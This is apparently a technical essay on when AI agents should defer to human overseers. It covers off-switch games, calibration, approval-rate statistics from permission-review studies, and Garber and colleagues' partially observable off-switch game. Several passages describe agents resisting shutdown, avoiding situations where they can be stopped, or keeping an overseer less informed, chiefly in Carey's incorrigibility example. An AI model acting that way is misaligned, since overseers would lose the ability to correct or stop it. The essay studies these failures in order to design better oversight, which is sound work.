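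A more durable reason to defer is that the overseer may keep acquiring facts that the agent lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this possibility in their case for an off switch. Suppose Robbie knows Harriet's tastes completely, but each trip depends on something only she has heard, such as whether her meeting is still on. If trips are worth 10 on average with a standard deviation of 10, a perfect answer is worth about 0.8 every time, however many she has already given. Robbie could ask for the fact instead of permission, then decide for itself. Deferring is better when Harriet can't explain what she knows in the time available, or when Robbie wouldn't know how to interpret it.

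Asking Harriet doesn't help if she has nothing to tell Robbie. A comment in the forum discussion *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* notes that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is information to gain. Suppose a seaside hotel is worth +60 in sunshine and −40 in rain, with even odds. G is 30 and L is 20, so a perfect judge would be worth 20 to Robbie. But Harriet can't predict the weather either. She approves because the average is +10, so Robbie learns nothing from her answer that would change its choice.

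### Learning from another source

If the agent can learn U from another source, it may bypass the overseer when using that source lowers its payoff less than asking her does. Suppose Robbie could learn for certain from Harriet's past bookings whether U is negative, and reading them lowers the payoff by 0.5, while asking her lowers it by 1. Reading them and then deciding is worth 17.5, and deferring is worth 17, so Robbie bypasses her.

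Access to a less reliable source reduces the value of asking the overseer but does not remove it. Records about as accurate as the fallible Harriet would support a booking 90% of the time when it was good and 20% of the time when it was bad. If reading them involved no loss of utility, they would raise the expected utility from 10 to 14.6. A perfect overseer could then add at most 3.4 on average, instead of 8.

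Her answer would be worth 2.6 after a favourable record and 4.7 after an unfavourable one. If asking her cost 3, Robbie would ask only after an unfavourable record. After a favourable one, it would book without asking, although about one in eight of those bookings would be a mistake. If asking cost less than 2.6, Robbie would ask in both cases.

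## Estimating the probabilities, the stakes and the overseer's reliability

An agent with poor estimates of G, L and the overseer's approval rates can compare its three options correctly and still choose badly. Suppose Robbie believes that the hotel's value is uniform between −10 and 90, but it is actually uniform between −40 and 60. Harriet approves a good hotel with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Robbie calculates that booking is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 36.35, so it books. Booking actually earns 10 on average, and asking would have earned 14.6.

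Underconfidence loses value too. If the range really were −10 to 90 and Robbie believed it was −40 to 60, Robbie would ask and earn 36.35 instead of 40.

Many errors don't change the choice, because deferring remains best unless the estimated G/L leaves a certain range. With Harriet's rates, that range runs from 0.22 to 8, and the true ratio is 2.25. Robbie would have to overestimate every hotel's value by about 14 before it stopped asking.

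The results of Robbie's bookings would eventually reveal its mistake, because it expects one booking in ten to disappoint Harriet and four in ten do. Asking her first would reveal the mistake without the bad bookings, because she would refuse 38% of the proposals instead of the 17% that Robbie's belief implies. But an overconfident agent doesn't ask, so it never sees those refusals.

### Calibration

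An agent is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. We can check its estimates of the chance of a gain by grouping its past actions by the probability it gave them and counting how many in each group helped. If actions rated at 90% helped only 60% of the time, the agent should treat a 90% estimate as 60%. With an average gain of 30, an average loss of 20 and Harriet's approval rates, that correction changes the agent's best choice from booking without asking to asking first.

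Calibration alone doesn't make the estimates useful. If Harriet would like 60% of the hotels in a city, an agent that gives every hotel a 60% chance of pleasing her is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good hotel from a bad one. Researchers usually measure the ability to tell successes from failures by the AUROC, the probability that the agent gave a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Neither calibration nor the AUROC covers the sizes of the gains and losses, which the agent has to estimate separately.

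### Can language models predict their own failures?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested large language models on a choice between acting and doing nothing. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it failed, and it could see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them, which made accepting everything and declining everything both worth $0 on average. G and L were both 0.5, so a model with perfect foresight would have earned an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

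Over 512 such sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Sonnet 3.5 didn't get better at telling the contracts apart. It could already do so to some extent, but it had made little use of that ability while it accepted nearly everything.

Every model remained overconfident, predicting success more than half the time after repeatedly failing half the time. Their choices were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility given those predictions, so the poor results came mainly from the estimates, as in Robbie's case. Many of the larger models were also averse to risk, and a small fall in confidence made them decline many more contracts, which partly made up for their overconfidence.

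In a simpler experiment, the models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and all of them guessed too high. In a third experiment, they worked through 499 longer software tasks and gave a new estimate after each step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

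OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact figures are out of date. The experiments also measured only whether a model could complete a task. Code that works can still do something its user didn't want, so an agent deciding whether to ask has to consider both whether it might fail at the task and whether the user would want the result.

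Training can improve the estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches the task's outcome. In two text-based environments, the method gave a fairly small model a usable early warning of failure without reducing its success rate. The model learned which tasks it tended to fail, but not which of its attempts at a given task would fail. The warning is therefore more useful for deciding whether to consult someone at the start than for deciding when to stop and ask partway through.

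### Do agents ask when they should?

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave some requirements unstated. These omissions are most common in information-finding tasks, where an agent could learn the missing requirements by asking. GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of these cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

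The agents also asked mostly about the wrong things. Of 609 questions, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the remaining 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

When users said they wanted to review an action first, the agents asked in 78% of cases, compared with 16% when users told them to go ahead. The agents also asked slightly more often on tasks they found harder, so comparing all the runs that included a question with all those that didn't is misleading. When *PersonaCUABench* compares runs of the same task, four models did better when they asked and five did better when they didn't.

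An agent could reach a 100% rate of asking by asking about everything, so a high rate isn't evidence of good judgement. *AgentAbstain* (2026) therefore pairs each situation in which the agent should hold back with a similar one in which it should act. Its survey of earlier tests describes ten language models that asked too few questions, a bias that worsened as conversations grew longer. In another test, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

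### The optimizer's curse

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value will tend to overestimate that action's value, even if its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse*. An action often ranks first partly because its estimate was too high.

Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so choosing that option leads to an average disappointment of 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, though more slowly than the original paper reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed the difference to an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment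 is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported, even though the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time.

More options make the problem worse. If all the options are equally good, the highest of 10 estimates is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the highest of 30 by about 2.

The curse can lead an agent to skip a question it should have asked. Suppose the value to Harriet of a city's hotels averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and the error in Robbie's estimate of each has a standard deviation of 20. Robbie looks at ten hotels and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is about 34, but the hotel is worth only about 7.

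The remedy in *The optimizer's curse* is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods, which combine each estimate with what the agent knew beforehand. With normal distributions, the agent moves each estimate towards the average of all the options. The fraction of the distance from that average that it keeps is

s² / (s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of the true values and e is that of the errors. Here the fraction is 100/500, or one-fifth, which turns 34 into 7.

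If Robbie uses the estimate of 34 without adjusting it, with an error of 20, it calculates L as about 0.35. After the adjustment, L is about 1.13. If asking a perfect overseer lowers the payoff by 1, Robbie should ask, but it would book without asking if it used the unadjusted estimate.

A calibration check can easily miss this error, because Robbie's raw estimates are correct on average across all ten hotels, and only the hotels it picks do worse than predicted. The check therefore has to cover the chosen actions separately. The adjustment also requires a value for s, and an agent that overestimates how much hotels really differ will adjust too little.

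### Rare, large losses

L can depend almost entirely on an event the agent has never seen. Suppose deleting a certain kind of file is worth +1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −2,000 in the other. G is about 1 and L is 2, so the agent shouldn't delete such files on its own. An agent that watches 500 deletions has about a 61% chance of seeing no disaster. If it sees none and relies on that experience alone, it will estimate L as zero and conclude that asking is pointless.

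To rule out with about 95% confidence that L exceeds G, the agent needs a run of harmless cases about three times the ratio of the loss to the gain. This is because a run of n cases without a disaster would have only about a 5% chance if the true rate of disaster were 3/n. After 500 harmless cases, for example, a rate of 0.6% is still plausible. If the loss is 2,000 times the gain, that rate would make L about 12, and the agent would need about 6,000 harmless cases to rule out that L exceeds G.

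Deferring can hide losses as well. When Harriet refuses a booking, nobody finds out how bad it would have been. Suppose 40% of Robbie's proposals are bad, and Harriet approves good ones at a rate of 0.9 and bad ones at a rate of 0.2. Good bookings that she approves then make up 54% of all proposals and bad ones 8%, so only 13% of completed bookings are bad. If Robbie learned only from completed bookings, it would estimate G/L at about 10 instead of 2.25. That is above 8, so Robbie would stop asking, and the share of bad bookings would return to 40%. To avoid this, Robbie has to count refusals as evidence about its proposals.

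Data on harmful actions are scarce even for companies with many users. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated overseer, a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, a programming agent, in place of the user. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The second set is small because each case required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to catch and label it.

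The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and let through 17% of the overeager ones. The 10,000 ordinary actions give an accurate figure for a+, about 0.996. With only 52 overeager actions, a− could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.30. Even an exact a− would measure only how often harmful actions get through, while L depends on how much damage each would do.

### What an approval rate leaves out

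An overseer's overall approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it reveals little about how well she judges. If 90% of proposals are good, an overseer who approves 95% of the good ones and 75% of the bad ones approves 93% overall (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75). An overseer who approves all of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones also approves 93%.

The best choice can differ between the two. In this table, a good action is worth +1, doing nothing is worth 0, and the first column gives the loss from a bad action.

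| Loss from a bad action | Acting | Deferring, rates 0.95 and 0.75 | Deferring, rates 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| 15 | −0.60 | −0.27 | 0.45 |

Asking the second overseer is always worthwhile. With the first, the agent should act without asking when the loss is 1, ask when it is 5 and do nothing when it is 15.

An approval rate of 93% narrows a+ to between 0.92 and 1, because most of the proposals are good, but a− could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. The approval rate is therefore least informative about how the overseer responds to harmful actions, which is usually what we most want to know.

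Separating the two rates requires knowing which proposals were good without relying on the overseer's answer. An independent reviewer with more time could label a sample of proposals, or a tester could slip in requests already known to be harmful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a user study, labels 7 of the agent's 18 actions as overreach and the rest as required by the task. It compares people asked to approve each action, people who see only what an automated reviewer passes on to them, and people who write standing rules in advance.

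*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) also includes both unsafe and legitimate requests, and it varies what the overseer sees. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four interfaces. Two interfaces contained the same facts, but one listed them by time and the other organised them around the combined consequences of the agent's actions. Any difference between those two groups would mean that a+ and a− depend on the layout of the request as well as on the person reading it.

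### How people review agents' requests

Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many people are approving by reflex. The rate alone can't establish that, because if 99% of the requests were harmless, an overseer who refused every harmful one and 2% of the others would also approve 97%. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because they read plans more carefully or because plans contain more to object to.

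Anthropic also measured a− directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. If the classifier's mistakes and the testers' had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. Having a person review the commands the classifier let through would therefore have added less protection than you would expect from the testers' overall catch rate.

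The experiment supports a product that Anthropic sells. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Even so, the result is much more informative than the approval rate.

To see what it implies for deferring, suppose people approve 97% of harmless requests. This is roughly right if nearly all requests in ordinary use are harmless, though it combines figures from two groups of people. The last row uses the classifier's results from the earlier test.

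| Overseer | a+ | a− | Deferring is best when G/L is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.86 and 5.7 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 and 1.7 |
| Classifier | 0.996 | 0.17 | 0.17 and about 200 |

By the end of a long session, asking the overseer is hardly ever the best choice. Each question takes time to answer and makes later answers less reliable, so an agent that sends fewer trivial requests preserves the overseer's attention for serious ones.

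*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Even an attentive overseer can't tell from such a request whether the action is good or bad.

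People may not know how closely they read permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read these requests carefully. The study also found that practitioners judged the same permission differently depending on the task, its scope and the environment, so an overseer may need separate approval rates for different kinds of action.

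Approval records also don't show when users stop an action later. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users more often approve actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more. Counting only their approvals would make their supervision look weaker than it is. But interrupting works only if the user notices in time and the damage is reversible.

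### When the agent's model is wrong

In the cases so far, the agent has understood the problem correctly but had the wrong numbers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* considers a robot whose designers made an error in the reward function itself, which the robot cannot correct by any amount of learning within that function.

In Carey's example, an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, depending on her preferences, which she knows and the robot doesn't. The robot has the correct reward function in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a sign error makes it assign a value of 54 instead of −50. The faulty robot is still uncertain about her preferences, but it rules out a loss because it thinks the action is worth either 2 or 54.

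A correct robot calculates G = 1 and L = 25 and has good reason to accept being switched off. The faulty one calculates G = 28 and L = 0. When the human orders it to shut down, it learns something about her preferences, but by its calculation nothing she could want would make shutting down the better choice, so it carries on. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the action is harmful, and these cases lower the expected value of the whole game by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human has no strategy that makes the game worth playing.

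Carey then supposes that the robot must obey a shutdown order whatever it calculates. The human can now tell the robot to take a safe alternative worth 1, and switch it off if it ignores her. A working robot then yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation where she can give the shutdown order if it can, and the game then has a negative value again.

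Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this. A large reward makes even a robot that is working properly switch itself off. A reward that exactly matches what the robot expects from carrying on leaves it indifferent, like the robot described by Soares and colleagues. An indifferent robot might dismantle the switch just to reuse the parts.

Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problem as a sign error, for example if the prior gives zero probability to the human's actual preferences.

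*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* accepts that the problem is real but replies that any safety method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. Carey answers that a shutdown button is for cases where other safeguards have already failed. Some part of the system has to work, but it should be a small module that engineers can verify, not the whole prior and reward function.

### Obedience and missing features

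In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask how much a robot should rely on its own model of what a human wants. In their game, the human gives an order at every step. She is noisily rational, so some of her orders are mistakes. The robot treats the orders as evidence about her preferences and decides whether to follow the latest one.

A robot that has a correct model and chooses the best action given everything it has learned does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order. If the person giving the orders makes mistakes, the robot can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain over pure obedience, though it learns from her more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence.

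This advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose Robbie describes hotels only by price and distance from the centre, while Harriet also cares about noise. When she turns down a cheap, central hotel on a busy road, Robbie can only infer that she has made a mistake or that she dislikes cheap, central hotels. Either way, it draws the wrong conclusion and may override a correct order.

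Milli and colleagues simulated a robot choosing among ten actions for a human whose preferences depended on ten features. When the robot's model lacked some of these features, it obeyed less often than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When its model included irrelevant features, it obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

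They also propose a way for the robot to notice that a feature is missing. It obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether each order, taken by itself, makes sense under some set of preferences it can represent. Suppose Robbie offers Harriet three hotels:

| Price | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|
| £100 | 1 km |
| £150 | 2 km |
| £200 | 3 km |

If she orders the robot to choose the second hotel, no fixed weights on price and distance can explain her order, because any weighting that favours the second hotel over the first favours the third even more. Something else about the hotel must matter to her. If this happens often, the robot should go on obeying after the trial period. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders was enough to improve the results of robots with missing features, and it did no lasting harm to the others.

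The test relies on a robot that picks whichever preferences make the orders most probable, without using a prior. Such a robot has the further advantage of acting the same way whatever level of human error it assumes, because assuming a noisier human rescales its estimates without changing their ranking. This advantage doesn't help an agent decide whether to ask, because that decision depends on how large the possible gains and losses are compared with the overseer's errors.

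Carey points out a fault that the test would miss. Suppose the robot can't distinguish two actions and treats them as one, and the human always orders the better one. The robot predicts every order correctly and passes the test, then carries out the worse action each time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders indefinitely while believing that it was obeying them.

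### Making the agent more uncertain

Since overconfident agents ask too rarely, a designer might make the agent less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulate this with a designer who programs a robot for customers she hasn't met. She knows how the action's value varies among customers, and each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of how much the action is worth to them. The designer can make the robot more uncertain by telling it that these estimates are noisier than they are.

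The robot then defers more readily, but it produces the most value on average when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Any more or less uncertainty lowers that average.

A robot that is too uncertain about an action's value loses value partly because it asks unnecessary questions, and an overseer who makes mistakes may then block good actions. For example, an action might have a mean value of 1, and the overseer's errors a standard deviation of 1. If the robot believes the action's value has a standard deviation of 2, it expects asking to add about 0.32 compared with acting without asking, but if the true standard deviation is 0.5, asking loses about 0.13.

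The loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from. A robot that is unsure what its customer wants can't tell which action to propose, and the customer in this game can only accept or refuse the proposal, so she can't replace a mediocre action with a better one. Having more options also worsens the optimizer's curse, so both overconfidence and underconfidence cause larger losses.

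The simulation compares the robot's uncertainty with a correct value that real designers don't know. Designers who have to guess may set the uncertainty too high or too low, and these errors may not be equally serious. With a perfect overseer, an unnecessary question loses at most c, the penalty for asking, while omitting a necessary one loses min(G, L) − c, which can be very large. This favours too much uncertainty over too little. With a fallible overseer, an unnecessary question can also block a good action and make the overseer less attentive to the next request.

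## When the agent knows things the overseer does not

An overseer who reasons perfectly can still give the wrong answer if the agent has seen something she hasn't. The original off-switch game leaves this case out, since its human knows everything relevant that its robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give both sides private information. They point out that the machines people most worry about being unable to switch off may also see more than their users, because they have more sensors and compute faster. When the agent has private information, it may do best to bypass the overseer even when she is perfectly rational and they share the same goals.

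### States, observations and policies

A *state* in this game covers everything that affects the payoff, including the overseer's tastes. The state is random, and the agent and the overseer each receive a private *observation*, which may reveal part of the state exactly or only give evidence about it. The moves are the same as in the original game, and both sides receive the same payoff, which depends only on the state and on whether the action went ahead. In every example below, the payoff without the action is 0, so the payoff with it is U.

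A *policy* is a rule that assigns a move to each possible observation. The agent's policy chooses one of its three options, and the overseer's policy chooses whether to approve or refuse. An *optimal policy pair* is a pair with the highest possible expected payoff. Because the agent and overseer share a payoff, random policies can do no better than the best fixed ones.

As in the original game, Garber and colleagues assume that the agent can ask the overseer questions without penalty, that there is only one decision, and that the overseer is rational. Any reason not to defer must therefore come from the private information.

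### The file-deletion example

A user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which it has. Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files. The payoffs from running the code are:

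| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 2.0, the average payoff is +2, so the user approves. On version 1.0, it is −1, so she refuses. The code runs only on version 2.0 (the bottom row), so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The user still approves only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. To check that no other pair of policies beats this, we can find the assistant's best reply to each of the user's four possible policies. The numbers in brackets show what each reply is worth once the assistant has seen the code.

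| User approves | Best reply with legacy code | Best reply with modern code | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Run it (1) | Any move (0) | 0.5 |
| Only on 1.0 | Ask (1.5) | Run it or do nothing (0) | 0.75 |
| Only on 2.0 | Run it (1) | Ask (2.5) | 1.75 |
| Always | Run it or ask (1) | Any move (0) | 0.5 |

Comparing G, L and the approval rates also explains the third row. With legacy code, U is +3 or −1 with equal probability, so G is 1.5 and L is 0.5. With modern code, G and L are both 2.5.

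| Code | G | L | a+ | a− | Asking | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Modern | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The user judges modern code perfectly, but with legacy code she approves the bad case and refuses the good one, although she is equally rational and follows the same policy. Her approval rates therefore depend on what the agent has seen. Averaged over both kinds of code and weighted by the stakes, a+ is 5/8 and a− is 1/6. An agent that used these averages would value asking about legacy code at about 0.85, when it is actually worth −0.5.

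All of this assumes the assistant has identified the code correctly. Suppose a fraction ε of the code it takes for legacy code is really modern. Running that code is then worth 1 − ε and asking is worth 3ε − 0.5, so the assistant should ask only if ε is above 3/8. If ε is 1/2, an assistant that never doubts its identification runs the code and gets 0.5, when it would have got 1 by asking.

### When one side has nothing to add

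The agent's observation is *redundant* if it reveals nothing about the state beyond what the overseer's observation reveals. Garber and colleagues prove that in this case there is an optimal policy pair in which the agent always defers. The original off-switch game is a special case of this result.

If the agent had an exact copy of the overseer's observation, the overseer could achieve alone anything the two could achieve together, so the agent would lose nothing by always deferring. The real agent has at most a degraded copy, which can't raise the best attainable payoff, and the overseer's decisions are the same as before, so deferring still loses nothing. This holds even if the overseer doesn't know the whole state. For example, a junior doctor who has read only a summary of the consultant's notes loses nothing by deferring to the consultant, even if the notes leave the diagnosis uncertain.

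Conversely, if the overseer's observation is redundant because the agent already knows everything she knows, the agent loses nothing by ignoring her. There is then an optimal pair of policies in which the agent never defers, however well the overseer reasons.

An optimal pair maximises her payoff by definition, but Garber and colleagues argue that an agent that avoids shutdown to do this may still be a worry, because a payoff function may not capture everything people want. The robots with missing features that Milli and colleagues simulated show one way this could happen.

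### Why better information can reduce asking

Giving the agent or the overseer more information never lowers the best attainable payoff, because both can ignore it. But the agent may ask a better-informed overseer fewer questions, as a variant of the file-deletion example shows.

The user's system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability. The code is equally likely to be type A, written for 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, written for 1.1 and 2.0. As before, only the assistant sees the type.

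| User's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of her version number, she approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, because running either type on an unknown 1.x system loses on average. If she sees the full number, she does best to approve on 1.1 and 2.0 and refuse on 1.0.

| | G | L | Acting | Asking, first digit only | Asking, full number |
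|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Type B | 2 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |

At first the assistant should always ask, which gives an expected payoff of 1. Once the user can read the full number, it should ask about type B but run type A without asking, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. She can then judge type B perfectly, but she can't see the type, so she would apply the same rule to type A, approving the −2 and refusing the +1. The reversal still occurs if we replace the −2 with any number between −4 and −1.

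Making the agent less informed can also stop it from asking. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a user's code, at the risk of adding new ones. The user knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant sees whether there are few, some or many bugs. All six combinations are equally likely.

| User | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
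| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

The user approves if she is a novice and refuses if she is an expert. With few bugs, the assistant should ask. With some bugs, it should also ask, because asking is worth 1.5 and acting is worth 1. With many bugs, it should act, because acting is worth 3 and asking is worth 2.

If the assistant can't tell "some" from "many", acting averages 2 over those two cases and asking averages 1.75, so it acts in both. The payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3, and the assistant asks in one of the three cases instead of two. A designer who hid the bug count to make the assistant more deferential would therefore make it perform worse and ask less often.

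In both examples, information changes the combinations of circumstances in which the pair can choose to act. In the three-version example, knowing the full version number lets them run the code everywhere except where it loses 5, which they could not do before. To act in the best available combination, the assistant sometimes has to ask more often and sometimes less often. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. The original file-deletion problem, at least, looks common, because it requires only that the assistant understands the code and the user knows her own machine.

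### What messages change

The obvious remedy is for the agent and overseer to tell each other what they have seen. Garber and colleagues let each send one free message from a fixed list before either moves. If the agent has a separate message for every possible observation, it can tell the overseer everything it has seen and then always defer. If the overseer can report everything instead, the agent never needs to defer.

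In the original file-deletion example, one yes-or-no message from either side raises the payoff from 7/4 to 2, the maximum possible. The assistant can report the type of code, which lets the user make every decision correctly, or the user can report her version, which lets the assistant do so. But only the first arrangement gives the assistant a reason to keep asking, so a designer who values oversight should put the effort into the agent's reports.

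A partial report can lead the assistant to ask less often. In the paper's example, the assistant sees one of three things and the user independently sees one of four equally likely things. Each cell in this table is the payoff times the probability of what the assistant has seen, so the expected payoff is a quarter of the sum of the cells in which the action goes ahead.

| User sees | Assistant sees A1 | Assistant sees A2 | Assistant sees A3 |
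|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the assistant should always ask. The user approves only in the last row, and the payoff is 30/4 = 7.5. With two messages, the assistant can tell her whether it has seen A1 or A2, and she can then approve the 5 in each of those columns. It has no message left for A3, where it should act without asking, and the payoff rises to 39/4 = 9.75. With three messages, the assistant should again always ask, and the payoff is 41/4 = 10.25. A1 and A2 can be as improbable as we like, so adding a second message can change the best policy from always asking to hardly ever asking.

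As printed, the example contains a tie that the proof does not account for. With two messages, the assistant could send the A2 message for A3 as well and always ask. The user would then approve A3 in the second row and refuse it in the third, and that column would therefore yield 9, the same as acting alone. Raising the 1 in the table to 1.5 breaks the tie, and the conclusion then holds.

The assistant may also ask less when the overseer is limited in what they can say. In another example, most mistakes lose 30 and some gains are worth only 1. With a yes-or-no message from the user, the assistant knows when it can safely ask about the small gains. Without one, it does nothing in those cases, and the payoff falls from 1.3 to 1. The assistant asks less but doesn't escape anyone's control, because it shuts itself down instead of asking.

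### An overseer who ignores why she is being asked

A user can learn something from the fact that the assistant asked. Under the optimal policies in the original file-deletion example, the assistant asks only about modern code, so a user who knows its policy can infer that the code is modern. Busy people may not reason this way, so Garber and colleagues also consider a user who judges each request as if the assistant asked about everything. This doesn't change the results of the earlier examples with a better-informed user and a less-informed assistant, because the user's decisions there don't depend on the inference.

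With such a user, though, better information can lower the payoff. Suppose the user sees the row, the assistant sees the column, and all six cases are equally likely.

| User sees | Assistant sees A | Assistant sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

In row 2, the average is −0.5, so she refuses. The assistant then does best by asking every time, which gives a payoff of 1/3. If she could tell only whether she was in row 3, she would approve in rows 1 and 2, because their combined average is +0.25. The assistant could then ask after seeing A and do nothing after seeing B, for a payoff of 1/2. The assistant therefore has an incentive to keep her less informed, even though its goals are the same as hers. A user who understood that the assistant asked only after seeing A would approve in row 2, which would remove the incentive.

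### Blackwell's ordering

These examples raise the question of when one party should want another to decide, whatever the stakes. In papers published in 1951 and 1953, the statistician David Blackwell developed a way to compare sources of information. One source is more informative than another if we can reproduce the second by adding noise to the first, without looking at the state again. The noisy copy is called a *garbling*. Blackwell's theorem implies that the more informative source is at least as good for every decision, whatever the payoffs.

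In the hotel example, the first overseer has approval rates of 0.9 and 0.2, and the second has rates of 0.7 and 0.4. Changing 26% of the first overseer's yeses to noes and 31% of her noes to yeses would produce the second overseer's rates. Anyone choosing whose answers to use should therefore prefer the first overseer's, whatever G and L are.

Many pairs of overseers cannot be ranked this way. A third overseer might approve half of good actions and 1% of bad ones. Neither this overseer nor the first is a garbling of the other. With G = 18 and L = 8, deferring to the first is worth 14.6 and deferring to the third is worth about 8.9. If L is 100 instead, deferring to the first is worth −3.8 and deferring to the third is worth 8.

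The party with more informative evidence also shouldn't always make the decision. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1. The overseer's evidence is right 80% of the time and the agent's 70%, with independent errors. The overseer's evidence is more informative in Blackwell's sense, because the agent's is equivalent to hers with a sixth of the readings reversed at random. If the agent always defers, the expected value is 0.70. If it acts when its own evidence is favourable and otherwise defers, the expected value is 0.72.

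The agent's evidence ranks below the overseer's in Blackwell's ordering, but the agent could still use it to catch some of her mistakes. The ordering determines only which source to use if you can have just one. The agent can always defer without losing anything, whatever the stakes, only if its actual observation adds nothing to hers.

The ordering needs one more condition when two people hold the information. Suppose each sees one of two coins, and an action is worth +2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. The best expected payoff is 3/4. If the overseer instead learns only whether the coins differ, and the agent learns nothing, the payoff rises to 1. Neither side now sees its own coin, but what the overseer learns depends partly on the agent's coin. Garber and colleagues therefore count one arrangement as less informative than another only if it adds noise to each side's observation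 separately. The noise on the two sides may depend on shared randomness, provided that randomness is unrelated to the state.

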